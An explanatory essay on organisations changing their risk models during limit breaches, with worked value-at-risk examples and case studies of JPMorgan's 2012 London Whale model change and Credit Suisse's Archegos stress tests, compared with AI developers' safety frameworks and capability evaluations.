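# Changing the risk model during a limit breach: evidence from banks and AI developers

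## Risk limits, risk models and the three ways to end a breach

A risk limit is the highest measured risk that an organisation allows before it must act. Banks set limits for trading desks, business lines and the whole firm. They measure risk with a risk model, a procedure that turns positions into a number or a rating. In the past few years, developers of advanced AI have built something similar. They test their systems for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and promise stronger safeguards once a system reaches a stated level.

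In both banking and AI development, the organisation subject to a risk limit usually also runs the model that measures the risk. When a reading goes over the limit, the organisation can take less risk or measure the risk differently. JPMorgan, the largest US bank, changed its model in January 2012, a few months before it disclosed a loss of billions of dollars on the trades the model measured. But models are sometimes wrong, and a firm that could never replace one would be stuck with its errors. It is hard to keep the measurement independent of the people it constrains while still letting them replace a bad model.

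### Value-at-risk

The standard risk measure in banking is value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio has a stated probability of not exceeding over a set period. The Basel Committee, in which bank supervisors agree international standards, describes VaR in its *Market risk terminology* as a measure of the "worst expected loss" at a chosen confidence level. This is a little misleading, because losses should exceed a one-day 95% VaR on about one day in twenty, and VaR doesn't show by how much.

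Let L be the portfolio's loss over the period, with a gain counting as a negative loss. VaR at confidence level α is the α-quantile of L, the smallest number v for which the probability that L ≤ v is at least α.

VaR(α) = min { v : P(L ≤ v) ≥ α }

The textbook chapter *Historical Simulation and Extreme Value Theory* describes historical simulation as the most popular way to estimate the probabilities. The analyst takes the daily market movements of the recent past, applies each one to today's portfolio, and treats the results as the range of possible outcomes for tomorrow.

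Suppose a desk holds $100 million of a bond fund. Applied to a holding of that size, the fund's last twenty daily price changes give these profits and losses, in millions of dollars, oldest first:

+0.4, −0.6, +1.1, −2.9, +0.3, −1.2, +0.8, −3.6, +1.5, −0.2, +0.6, −0.9, +0.2, +1.3, −0.5, +0.7, −1.6, +0.1, +0.9, −0.3

The largest losses, in millions of dollars, are 3.6, 2.9, 1.6 and 1.2. On nineteen of the twenty days, or 95% of them, the desk made money or lost no more than $2.9 million, so its one-day 95% VaR is $2.9 million.

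Twenty days is far too few for real use, because the result depends on two bad days. A quantile convention that took the single worst day would give a VaR of $3.6 million. The expected shortfall, which is the average of the losses beyond VaR, is also $3.6 million in this example. Bank capital rules for market risk have moved to expected shortfall, but supervisors still use VaR to check a model against results.

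### Breaches and exceptions

If the desk's limit is $2.5 million, a reading of $2.9 million is a limit breach. The breach means that measured risk is too high, but it doesn't suggest that the model is wrong. *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), published by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, sets out who should respond. The head of the business should promptly report the breach to the chief risk officer and senior management. The chief risk officer should take a material breach to the chief executive and the board if it threatens to push the firm past the total risk it has agreed to take. The board should make sure that someone acts.

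Now suppose that the fund falls the next day and the desk loses $3.1 million. Because the loss is larger than the VaR, it is a backtesting exception. Backtesting means comparing each day's profit or loss with the VaR for that day. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, in its chapter on backtesting, requires banks to make the comparison with both the actual profit or loss and a hypothetical one. The hypothetical figure revalues the previous evening's positions at the new day's prices, which excludes the effect of trading during the day.

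A single exception is little evidence that a model is wrong, because an accurate 95% model should produce twelve or thirteen in a year of 250 trading days. Thirty would suggest that the model understates risk, and three would suggest that it overstates risk.

A breach and an exception can each happen without the other. This desk could have thirty exceptions in a year without breaching a limit of $4 million, or breach a limit of $2.5 million every day under a perfectly accurate model. The desk should therefore examine its position after a breach and its model after a run of exceptions, when the model's readings probably need to be corrected upwards. Only a marked shortage of exceptions, or a demonstrable error in the data or the method, would justify a model with a *lower* reading, and a breach is not evidence of either.

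### Three ways to end a breach

The desk can get back under its limit in three ways, which the table illustrates. It can cut the exposure, here by selling a fifth of the holding. Management can raise the limit, here to $3 million. Or the bank can change the measure, here by replacing historical simulation with the assumption that daily results follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. The twenty results have a standard deviation of about $1.32 million. A normal variable falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean 5% of the time, so the new VaR is 1.645 × 1.32, or about $2.2 million.

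| Response ($ millions) | Holding | VaR | Limit | Loss if the worst of the twenty days recurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Cut the exposure | 80 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Raise the limit | 100 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Change the measure | 100 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

All three responses bring measured risk below the limit, but only the sale changes how much the desk could lose. The normal distribution is a standard textbook assumption, but it gives large losses a lower probability than this fund's record suggests.

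Raising the limit does not reduce risk either, but it is done openly. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) accepts that a business line may need a higher limit. Senior management and, where appropriate, the board must approve it, and the firm as a whole must stay within its agreed total, for instance because another business line has unused room. Someone therefore has to approve more risk, which nobody has to do when the measure changes, because the measured risk falls. The FSB's principles exclude the models that measure risk from the framework that governs limits, although they make the chief risk officer responsible for the integrity of the measurement.

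### Kinds of model change, and good reasons for them

"Changing the measure" can mean several things. Replacement swaps one method for another, as in the switch to the bell curve. Recalibration keeps the method but changes its settings. For example, if the desk's analysts keep historical simulation but use only the latest twelve days, the two worst losses drop out of the record and VaR falls to $1.6 million.

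A bank can also change what the model covers. Suppose it decides that $20 million of the fund is a long-term investment and takes that part out of the desk's calculation. The reading drops to $2.3 million, as it would if the desk had sold that part, but the bank still owns it. Finally, management can reinterpret the limit, which leaves the least trace because neither the reading nor the limit changes. The reading stays at $2.9 million and the limit at $2.5 million, but somebody rules that the limit was always meant for the monthly average, or was only a prompt for discussion.

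Any of these may be the right thing to do. If the $3.6 million loss were a typing error for $0.36 million, the second-largest loss in the corrected list would be $1.6 million. VaR would then be $1.6 million, and the desk would never have been in breach. Shortening the window also gives a VaR of $1.6 million, so an outsider who sees only the fall from $2.9 million cannot tell a corrected error from a convenient recalibration.

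The simplest reason to change a risk model is to fix an error. Firms also change models to cover new products, since a model built for bonds may be unable to represent an option on them. The Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses*, a 2012 briefing for the US Congress, lists changes in a portfolio's composition, new information about its assets and better techniques among the reasons firms revise VaR. Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and Citigroup had all changed their methods in the preceding years. The briefing also cites Christopher Finger, a founder of the risk-measurement firm RiskMetrics, who observed that such changes are generally modest and tend not to alter results dramatically. A large drop in VaR after a model change is therefore a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that the change was unjustified.

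A method can also have a built-in weakness. Pritsker (2001), in *The Hidden Dangers of Historical Simulation*, showed that historical simulation responds too little when risk changes. In the example, if markets became twice as volatile tomorrow, nineteen of the twenty days in the record would still come from the calm period. A bank would be right to replace such a model, often with one that gives higher readings in a crisis.

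Tests can also stop separating dangerous cases from harmless ones. Once every new AI system answers nearly all the questions in a test of biological knowledge, a high score no longer distinguishes a system that could help someone make a weapon from one that can only repeat what is in textbooks. The developer then needs a harder test, and until it has one, the old test gives it no grounds for declaring the system safe.

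A bank can see the effect of a model change through a parallel run, in which it operates the old and new models side by side on the same positions before switching. In the example, the run would show 2.9 and 2.2 for the same holding on the same day, making clear that the difference came from the model and not from a reduction in risk. It would not show which model was right. For that, the bank needs model validation, a check by people who did not build the model and do not use it to take risk. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other US regulators in April 2026, adds that challenging a model well takes expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get something changed.

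### When the reading also sets the capital

The incentive to prefer a low reading is stronger when money depends on it. Regulators require banks to fund part of their business with capital, such as shareholders' money, which can absorb losses. The requirement scales with risk-weighted assets (RWA), which are a bank's assets multiplied by weights for their riskiness. A $100 million loan with a weight of 50% adds $50 million to RWA. If the rule is 8% of RWA, the bank needs $4 million of capital for that loan. If the weight is cut to 25%, the bank needs only $2 million for the same loan to the same borrower.

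Some banks calculate part of their capital requirement with their own risk model, known as an internal model, which they need a supervisor's permission to use. The general provisions of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* also require the supervisor's prior approval for significant changes to the model. They note that the capital model will probably differ from the one a bank uses for day-to-day risk management, although the core design should be the same. Approval of the capital model therefore does not automatically extend to the model behind a desk's limit.

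### The AI counterparts, and where the comparison is weak

An AI developer's equivalent of a limits policy is its safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. A capability threshold is the level of capability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards, and an evaluation is a test used to judge whether an AI model has reached that level. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025. Nine of them set capability thresholds, and all twelve provided for revising the framework.

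Anthropic's framework at the time had a threshold for a model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To judge its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model against this threshold, the company ran trials of how much the model helped novices, tested how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and measured its accuracy on a public set of biology questions.

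A developer whose model reaches a threshold has three options similar to a bank's: it can add safeguards or hold the model back, raise the threshold, or change the evaluation. The first option is only roughly like selling bonds. A desk that sells a fifth of its holding cuts its potential loss by a fifth, but safeguards leave the model's capability unchanged and reduce risk only while they remain effective.

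Bank limits and AI thresholds also differ in how precisely they are worded. VaR is a dollar figure, so it is clear whether a given VaR exceeds its limit. Microsoft's framework, as METR quotes it, deliberately uses qualitative thresholds because they offer flexibility while the science is young. That is a fair reason, but such thresholds are much easier to reinterpret than a bank's limits. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI instead requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

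The comparison between banks and AI developers is weakest when it comes to checking forecasts against results. A trading desk learns its profit or loss every day, so after a year it can compare about 250 forecasts with what happened. AI developers have no such daily result for a capability threshold. A year without an AI-assisted biological attack could mean that the model is harmless, that the safeguards worked, or that nobody tried. Evaluations also tend to underestimate capabilities, since a model that fails a test might have passed with better prompting or tools. Only seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey stated an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing.

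Banks can check a risk model against actual results, but the check is not decisive. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* calculates the odds for a 99% VaR over 250 days. An accurate model will produce five or more exceptions 10.8% of the time, and a model that really covers only 97% of days will produce fewer than five 12.8% of the time. Over longer periods, the Committee concedes, comparing risk measures with actual results "would probably not be a meaningful exercise", because the portfolio will have changed. For rare losses over long horizons, a bank's risk model is nearly as hard to check as an AI developer's evaluation, so the bank must rely more on who chose the model and who could object.

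## JPMorgan's change of risk model in January 2012

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested the deposits that the bank had not lent out, about $350 billion in 2012. Most of the money went into safe bonds, but a small team in London also traded credit derivatives in the bank's Synthetic Credit Portfolio. A basic credit derivative works like insurance on a loan. One side pays a regular fee, and the other pays out if a borrower defaults. The team mostly traded contracts on indices, which each cover about a hundred companies, and on tranches, which are slices of an index's losses. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012.

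Most of what is publicly known about the case comes from two investigations. The bank's own Management Task Force, led by one of the bank's senior executives, reported in January 2013. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) in March. This 300-page bipartisan staff report draws on internal emails, recorded telephone calls and interviews. Four of the central figures in London refused to speak to the Senate's investigators and lived beyond the reach of a US subpoena, so the evidence about their motives is mainly what they wrote and said at the time.

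With the Task Force, the bank was once again assessing itself. In *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, a piece for Fortune, Gandel (2013) mocked the Task Force for declaring its views of the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, consistent with the conclusions he had reached himself. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a filing to investors, reports that a board committee did its own review and agreed in substance, though a footnote acknowledges that regulators might see the facts differently. The Task Force's verdict on senior management therefore deserves some suspicion, but its technical findings about the risk model are easier to trust because they embarrass the bank.

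### The order to cut risk-weighted assets

In December 2011 JPMorgan's management told the Chief Investment Office (CIO) to reduce its risk-weighted assets (RWA) so that the whole bank would need less capital. The straightforward way was to close positions, but the traders estimated that closing a large part of the portfolio would cost around $500 million because few others wanted the contracts.

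Changing the risk models was cheaper than selling positions. In an email that month, CIO staff set out how to cut RWA by $13 billion, and they expected $7 billion of it to come from model changes. Under the illustrative 8% capital rule, a $7 billion cut would free $560 million of capital without the bank having to sell any positions.

This email, sent several weeks before the CIO exceeded its VaR limit, shows that people in the office already thought of risk models as something they could adjust to reach a target, and that they had quantified the benefit. It doesn't show that anyone planned to escape the limit.

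To achieve the rest of the reduction, the traders chose a strategy that made the portfolio larger. The portfolio had been set up to gain if companies defaulted. The traders kept those positions and added opposite ones by selling protection on other indices, hoping that the two sides would offset each other. They did so poorly, because the contracts covered different companies and periods, so prices on one side could move without the other, and because the new trades soon outweighed the old.

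### The breach, 16 to 30 January

JPMorgan limited its one-day 95% VaR to $125 million for the whole firm and $95 million for the CIO. On 16 January 2012, the CIO's new trades pushed VaR over both limits. The firm was still in breach on 19 January, and its risk staff notified Dimon and other senior managers the next day.

Up to this point the bank was following the procedure that the Financial Stability Board would later recommend. The breach had been measured and reported to the top of the bank. But the notices also described a remedy, a new VaR model that the CIO had under review. On the positions of 18 January, the new model would lower the office's VaR by 44%, to $57 million, which was $38 million under the limit. That implies a VaR of about $102 million on the old model, $7 million over the limit.

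On 23 January Dimon and the firm's chief risk officer, John Hogan, approved a temporary increase in the firm's limit to $140 million until the end of the month. The CIO's limit rose to $105 million. A breach should lead to this kind of open decision, in which named people accept more risk for a stated period. When the period ended, they would have to accept the risk again, reduce the positions or find another solution.

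The readings kept rising, and by Friday 27 January the old model's reading for the CIO was $132 million, above even the temporary limit. The bank switched to the new model for that day's figures, and the reading fell to $66 million. The model validation group formally approved the new model on Monday 30 January, a day before the temporary limits were due to expire.

The CIO had thus gone from 39% over its ordinary limit to 31% under it without selling anything. An internal message that week had told senior managers that the breach would end once the new model was in place. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations judged that the bank had responded to warning signals by raising limits and changing models when it should have reduced its risky positions.

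### How the bank built and approved the model

Patrick Hagan, a mathematician in the CIO who worked with the London traders, built the new model. He was an expert in pricing derivatives, but the Task Force found that he had never built a VaR model and that he had asked for more support than he got. The CIO had considered using the investment bank's model for similar products but decided that its own approach would suit index contracts better, and the validation group agreed.

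It is reasonable for a specialist in the business to design a model, because people who trade a product often understand it best. But such a designer is not independent, and the validation that should have made up for this was weak. The Task Force found that CIO staff had pressed the validation group to hurry, and that the group had probably sped up its review as a result and in doing so may have been more willing to overlook operational flaws.

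The calculation ran on a set of spreadsheets, and each day somebody had to copy and paste figures from one to another by hand. The validation group considered this process prone to error but approved the model based on action plans for the CIO to automate the calculation later. The CIO had not finished automating it when the bank abandoned the model in May.

The bank also did not run the two models in parallel, which would probably have had no drawback except delay. A few weeks of results from both would have shown whether the gap between the models was stable, and any large change in the gap would have been a reason to look for a fault. The validation group compared some results, but only over a short period. The CIO lacked the historical position data for a longer backtest, and the reviewers did not insist on one.

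After the bank had dropped the model, its staff found an error in one of the formulas. The spreadsheet needed the relative change in certain market rates from one day to the next. Hagan had intended to divide the change by the average of the two rates:

relative change = (new − old) / ((new + old) / 2)

The spreadsheet divided by their sum:

relative change = (new − old) / (new + old)

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so dividing by the sum halved every change. If a rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%, the intended formula would give 0.2 / 2.1, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gave 0.2 / 4.2, or 4.8%. A model that uses market moves half their actual size will understate potential losses, and for a simple portfolio it will do so by half.

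The Task Force thought the error had probably halved the measured volatility, but could not tell how much this had lowered VaR or when the error had entered the spreadsheet. It is therefore unclear whether the error explains the entire drop from $132 million to $66 million. If it does, a corrected model would have produced a VaR of about $132 million on 27 January, the same as the model it replaced, and the breach would have continued.

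Some tranches also traded so seldom that their recorded prices stayed the same for days at a time. A model that uses such prices understates risk because it registers no movement on those days. The CIO tried to estimate the missing movements from contracts that traded more often, but the Task Force found that it did so inconsistently.

### The limit that stayed at $95 million

When the temporary increase lapsed, the CIO's limit went back to $95 million, but it was much looser than before because it now applied to a different measure.

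On 27 January the old model's risk figure was twice the new model's. At that ratio, a portfolio at the $95 million limit under the new model would have measured $190 million under the old one. The CIO could therefore take twice as much risk, as the old model measured it, before anyone had to report a breach. To keep the limit as tight as before, the bank would have had to halve it to $47.5 million.

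The CIO's risk staff proposed a lower limit of $70 million, but the bank did not adopt it. That limit might not have helped, because on 6 April the new model still put the CIO below it, at $68 million. The old model put the CIO at $192 million, so the ratio of the old figure to the new had grown from 2.0 to 2.8. The table converts each possible limit into its equivalent under the old model, using the ratio on each date.

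| Limit on the new model ($ millions) | Equivalent on the old model, 27 January | Equivalent on the old model, 6 April | In breach on 6 April, at a new reading of 68? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 (kept) | 190 | 268 | No |
| 70 (proposed) | 140 | 198 | No |
| 47.5 (fully rescaled) | 95 | 134 | Yes |

The CIO would have been $2 million below the proposed limit on 6 April, when the old model's reading was twice the original limit. It would have breached only the fully rescaled limit. It would also have breached that limit on 27 January, when the new model's reading was $66 million, so under that limit switching models would not have ended the original breach.

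There is a reasonable argument against rescaling the limit. A VaR limit of $95 million can be read to mean that the bank accepts a 5% chance of losing more than $95 million in a day. If the old model overestimated losses, the limit had restricted traders more than the bank intended, and a better model should allow them larger positions. On this view, halving the limit would have kept the restriction too tight.

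The argument holds only if the new model is right, which the bank had not established. It also assumes that management chose $95 million by thinking about losses. Managers often base limits on past readings instead. If they set a limit a little above a desk's normal readings of $60 million or $80 million, it makes sense only with the model that produced those readings. A bank that does not know how its limit was chosen can first rescale the limit to the new model, and raise it later in a separate decision that somebody has to defend.

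The growing ratio also means that a single conversion on the day of the switch would not have been enough. The two models responded differently to the trades that the CIO was adding. Once the bank looked only at the new model's reading, positions that this model treated as nearly riskless used up almost none of the limit, whether or not any trader intended this.

### The growth of the portfolio, and a second measure

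The face value of the portfolio's contracts grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March 2012. Face value is a crude guide to risk, because opposite positions can cancel. But the portfolio also lost $100 million in January, $69 million in February and $550 million in March, as valued at the time. On 23 March the head of the CIO, Ina Drew, ordered the traders to stop trading.

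From January to April, the CIO breached its various risk limits and advisory levels, not just the VaR limit, more than 330 times. One limit applied to how much the portfolio would lose if the cost of credit protection rose slightly across the market, and by April the portfolio was more than 1,000% over it. Risk staff considered that limit out of date and the measure poorly suited to a portfolio of offsetting positions. They may well have been right about the measure, but they left the limit in place, let the breach continue for months and did not introduce a better measure.

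The sharpest dispute was over the comprehensive risk measure, a new figure for capital calculations. It estimates the loss that a portfolio of credit positions has a 99.9% chance of not exceeding over a year. A group of modellers outside the CIO calculated the measure, and in early March they told the CIO that it had reached $6.3 billion, two or three times the earlier readings.

A senior risk manager in the CIO dismissed the results as "garbage". The head of the modelling group replied that the model was working and that the rise came from the positions. The CIO had added $33 billion of index exposure between January and February, a figure its own support staff had confirmed.

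The same office received two surprising numbers within about five weeks. Nobody checked the welcome halving of the VaR reading closely enough to find a division by the wrong number, but a manager presumed an error at once when the comprehensive risk measure more than doubled. Checking unwelcome readings more closely than welcome ones can push readings downwards even if everyone involved is honest, because errors that lower a reading are less likely to be corrected.

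The second measure had one advantage over VaR because people outside the CIO ran the model. The CIO could dispute the figure but not replace it, and someone with no stake in the trades could answer its objections. But the measure was used to calculate capital and had no trading limit attached, so the modellers could win the argument without anyone having to reduce the positions.

Although the measure's $6.3 billion reading was close to the eventual loss of $6.2 billion, it was probably still too low or left out something important. A loss near the 99.9% level should happen about once in a thousand years, and this one came within months. The traders kept adding positions in March, and by then the portfolio was so big that other firms could see its trades and bet against it. The reading was a good reason to stop and investigate, even if it wasn't an accurate forecast.

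### What the bank told investors and its supervisor

Newspapers reported on 6 April that a JPMorgan trader in London, whom they called the London Whale, had taken positions large enough to move the market. On 10 April the CIO booked a one-day loss of about $400 million. Three days later, when the bank presented its first-quarter results, Dimon dismissed the affair as a "tempest in a teapot".

In its results, the bank reported that the CIO's average VaR for the quarter was $67 million, compared with $69 million the quarter before. An investor would have concluded that the office's risk had barely changed. The bank did not mention that it had changed the model, although US securities rules require companies to explain material changes in the models behind such figures and to provide comparable numbers.

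On 10 May the bank disclosed that the portfolio had lost about $2 billion since the end of March. It also announced that it had gone back to the old model, and it restated the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter as $129 million. This was 36% above the CIO's limit and slightly above the firm-wide limit of $125 million.

Comparing the two published figures would have been as useful to outsiders as a parallel run would have been to people inside the bank. The $67 million figure alone made the business look steady. If outsiders had also had the other figure and the date of the switch, they could have asked why the risk had nearly doubled on the measure the bank had used until January.

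In July the bank moved most of the portfolio to its investment bank, and in the third quarter it replaced the old VaR model for these positions with another new one, which again gave lower readings. This time it disclosed the change. The bank made this revision under intense scrutiny and with no breach to escape, which lends some support to the idea that the old model was too conservative. But the positions had changed a good deal by then, so the revision does not show what the right reading was in January.

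The bank's main federal supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), had much of this information early. JPMorgan's regular risk reports to the OCC included the January breaches and mentioned a new model that would sharply cut the CIO's reading. The OCC had to approve models for calculating capital but not the model behind an internal limit, and it did not ask the bank to explain. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations blamed the bank for leaving information about the CIO out of some reports and describing the portfolio misleadingly, and blamed the OCC for failing to investigate breaches in its own files. The OCC opened an intensive inquiry only in May, shortly before the bank announced the losses.

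The subcommittee recommended that supervisors look closely at any model change that substantially lowers measured risk. In January 2012, a supervisor could have become suspicious without access to the model, because the same notice mentioned both a limit breach and a 44% reduction in measured risk.

### Was the old model wrong?

The people who changed the model had plausible reasons for doing so. Work on the new model began in 2011, well before the breach, partly because new capital rules were coming. The CIO believed that the old model overstated the portfolio's risk. Hagan pointed out that the old model had no backtesting exceptions in a year when a correct 95% model should have had about 12.

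This is real evidence. If a model is correct and the days are independent, the chance of no exception on any one day is 0.95, and the chance of none in 250 trading days is

0.95²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0000027

or about 1 in 370,000. As a test of whether the old model was correct, on these assumptions, the result could hardly be clearer.

The days were probably not independent, because market losses tend to cluster and a calm year has fewer of them. In an extreme case, exceptions would arrive in whole weeks, and a year would contain 50 independent draws instead of 250. The chance of seeing no exceptions would then be 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. This would still be evidence against the old model, but much weaker evidence.

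The reported losses may also be unreliable, because the profit or loss on contracts that rarely trade depends on somebody's estimate of the price. If that estimate stays the same for a week, the portfolio appears to lose nothing, and a model can avoid exceptions because the record is too smooth. The problem became much worse in early 2012. The subcommittee found that the London traders had begun to value their positions at the favourable end of the range of market prices, and by mid-March the difference amounted to $432 million on the traders' own spreadsheet.

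Even if the old model overstated risk, a year without exceptions does not show by how much. The following table gives the chance of such a year for different degrees of overstatement, assuming that daily results are independent and normally distributed around zero.

| If the correct VaR was | Chance of no exceptions in 250 days |
|---|---|
| equal to the old reading | 0.0003% |
| a third below the old reading | 18% |
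| half the old reading | 88% |
| a third of the old reading | almost 100% |

Cutting the risk estimate by a third, a half or two thirds would be consistent with the record. The more the old model overstated risk, the more likely a year without exceptions was, so anyone who judged new models by this test alone would always prefer the one with the lowest risk estimate. Choosing a replacement requires backtesting it for too many exceptions as well as too few. The CIO did not have the data to do this properly.

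The old model's clean record also came from a different portfolio. A year of results from 2011 is weak evidence of how accurate the model would be for positions that the traders opened in January 2012, or for a portfolio three times the size, in which the bank's own trades could move prices against it.

The portfolio lost about $400 million on 10 April, nearly six times the new model's reading of 6 April and twice the old model's. This is only a rough test of the two models, because one exception shows little about how often a model fails, and some of the loss may belong to earlier days when the traders had overvalued their positions. But it fits poorly with the claim that the old model was still too cautious in April.

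So the CIO had good reason to review the old model in 2011, and perhaps to expect a lower reading, but not to adopt this replacement on 30 January. A bank can keep applying the old model to the limit while it tests the new one, and ask for a higher limit in the meantime. JPMorgan had already asked for one a week before the change.

### Cause and intent

People in the CIO almost certainly wanted a lower risk reading. They had counted on model changes to reduce RWA, pressed the validation group to hurry, and in January presented the new model as the way to end the breach. The approval came a day before the temporary limits expired. That is unlikely to be a coincidence, although the project had been under way for months and might have finished then anyway.

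There is much weaker evidence that anyone knew the new model was wrong. The formula error looks like an accident, because someone who wanted to falsify the reading would have had simpler ways that were harder to discover. Hagan could have believed in good faith that a model with no exceptions was too strict. A person can want a lower number and also believe it is correct, so a rule that forbids only dishonest model changes would probably not have stopped this one.

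It is also uncertain how much of the loss the change caused. Under the old model, the CIO would have remained in breach through February and March, by more than a third on average. Dimon and Hogan would have had to keep renewing the higher limit, and raise it again as the portfolio grew. Each renewal would have given them a chance to ask what the traders in London were doing.

Senior managers might have renewed the higher VaR limit if asked. The bank had already raised that limit once without much difficulty, and it tolerated a reading more than 1,000% over another limit without cutting the positions. The new model removed the need to ask, so whether they would have refused is a guess.

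The case also cannot show how common such episodes are. Senate investigators examined JPMorgan's emails because the bank had lost $6.2 billion. A bank that changed its model during a breach would have attracted no inquiry if it then made a profit or had good reasons for the change. The case does establish that all this can happen at a large, well-regarded bank with a validation group and written limits, even when the chief executive receives the notices and the supervisor receives the reports.

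In January 2013 JPMorgan agreed to consent orders with the Federal Reserve and the OCC that required it to repair its controls. According to JPMorgan Chase, its board cut Dimon's pay for 2012 to $11.5 million, from $23 million the year before, and recovered as much pay as its rules allowed from the people most directly involved. The board's review committee also asked that directors receive more systematic reports on model approvals and on responses to significant limit breaches.

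In September 2013 the bank agreed to pay about $920 million: $300 million to the OCC, $200 million each to the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and £137.6 million to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. In October it agreed to pay another $100 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets. The SEC's case was about the bank's controls over valuation and what management told the board's audit committee, while the CFTC's was about the bank's heavy selling in the market at the end of February 2012. US prosecutors charged two of the London staff with hiding losses but dropped the charges in 2017, so no trial examined why the bank changed its model.

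## Other financial firms that changed or discounted a measure under pressure

Like JPMorgan, Credit Suisse, Deutsche Bank and Lehman Brothers changed how they measured a risk when the reading became inconvenient. In all three cases, the risk was growing. National Australia Bank kept its measure but let traders exceed the limit. The table distinguishes changing the measure from disregarding the reading and from raising the limit.

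| Firm | Changed the measure | Disregarded the reading | Raised the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Suisse, 2020–21 | Moved a client to a milder stress test | Discounted a second measure that staff distrusted | Several times |
| Deutsche Bank, 2008 | Used five valuation methods in about a year | – | – |
| Lehman Brothers, 2006–08 | Left a large deal out of the calculation for almost three months | Stayed over the limit for months | From $2.3 billion to $4.0 billion |
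| National Australia Bank, 2003 | – | Authorised hundreds of breaches | – |

### A milder stress test at Credit Suisse

Archegos Capital Management invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. It bet on the shares of a few companies through swaps, contracts in which Credit Suisse paid Archegos any gain on a share and Archegos paid the bank any loss. Archegos deposited margin, money that the bank could keep if Archegos failed to pay. Archegos failed to pay in March 2021, and the bank lost about $5.5 billion.

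The most detailed account is Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), by a committee of the bank's directors that hired a law firm to investigate. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, an opinion article on the trade website Risk.net, recommends reading such reports skeptically, but also says the British and American regulators' reports were sharply critical of the same business.

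The bank limited how much it could lose on Archegos in a stress scenario, a hypothetical fall in share prices. Its staff calculated this potential loss by estimating the loss in the scenario and subtracting the margin. The limit was $250 million, and by 12 August 2020 the calculated loss was $847 million. The scenario then in use, Severe Equity Crash, assumed that shares would fall by 30% in developed markets and 45% in emerging ones.

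At the end of August, the head of Prime Services Risk asked to switch Archegos to a scenario named Bad Week, which assumed falls of 20% and 30%. Credit Risk Management, which set the limits, agreed. On 1 September the reading was a little under $500 million, although Archegos had added to its positions in August.

Because the bank subtracted the margin after applying the shock, making the shock a third smaller cut the reading by more than a third. Take a client with $4 billion of shares in developed markets and $400 million of margin:

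Severe Equity Crash: 30% × 4,000 − 400 = $800 million

Bad Week: 20% × 4,000 − 400 = $400 million

Prime Services Risk was part of the business that earned money from Archegos, so it was not independent. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority also describes it as a "first line" function, meaning part of the business side, in its *Final notice from PRA to Credit Suisse*. The head of Prime Services Risk had previously dealt with Archegos in a sales role. Credit Risk Management was independent of the business but still approved the change. A few days later, one of Credit Risk Management's analysts complained to his supervisor that everyone he would have trusted to push back had left Prime Services Risk.

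The unit argued for the milder scenario on the grounds that Archegos held shares in large companies, which the bank could sell quickly, and that the bank could end the swaps on any day. This argument is reasonable, because the right scenario depends on how long a bank needs to close its positions. But the bank had always had the right to end the swaps, so that right was not a new reason in August 2020. In January 2021 Archegos estimated that selling its whole portfolio would take between two weeks and a month, but the bank kept using Bad Week until late February.

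Unlike JPMorgan's new model, Bad Week did not end the breach. The British subsidiary that held the swaps had its own limit of $400 million, and on 25 September the reading under its own severe scenario was $799 million. Credit Risk Management asked for a temporary limit of $900 million, adding as reassurance that the Bad Week reading was only $395 million. A senior risk officer approved the request without comment. In December the bank moved the swaps to another subsidiary with a limit of $800 million, which Archegos immediately exceeded. Early in 2021 the bank lowered Archegos's credit rating but doubled its main scenario limit to $500 million.

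Archegos also lowered the reading by betting against stock market indices, as the bank had asked. The scenarios assumed that all shares in a market would fall together, so gains on these bets offset losses on the shares Archegos had chosen. The bets gave little protection against the greater danger that those few shares would fall while the rest of the market did not.

In February 2021 Credit Suisse's head of Prime Services Risk learned that Archegos would have to post another $3 billion of margin if the bank applied its existing rules for Archegos's other account to the swaps. He asked an analyst for a more lenient set of rules, which would have required about $1.3 billion, but Archegos ignored that proposal. The bank's investigators found no evidence that he told Credit Risk Management about the $3 billion figure.

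The switch to Bad Week probably did not decide the outcome. The bank had already tolerated readings of more than three times the limit under the severe scenario, and Archegos's positions at the bank roughly doubled between September and March, to about $20 billion. The investigators found no fraud or ill intent. Staff had enough information to see the danger under either scenario, but the business feared losing the client.

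### Five valuation methods at Deutsche Bank

In 2008, Deutsche Bank changed how it valued a risk in its accounts. It had no limit to get back under, but a lower figure for the risk meant a higher value for its assets.

In 2005 and 2006 the bank had bought insurance against corporate defaults with a face value of about $98 billion. The sellers put up collateral worth only about 9% of that amount, and if the bank asked for more, they could walk away and forfeit what they had posted. As credit markets worsened, the insurance became more valuable, but the bank could not count on collecting more than the collateral. If a contract was worth $150 million and its collateral $100 million, the bank could lose the other $50 million, a danger known as gap risk.

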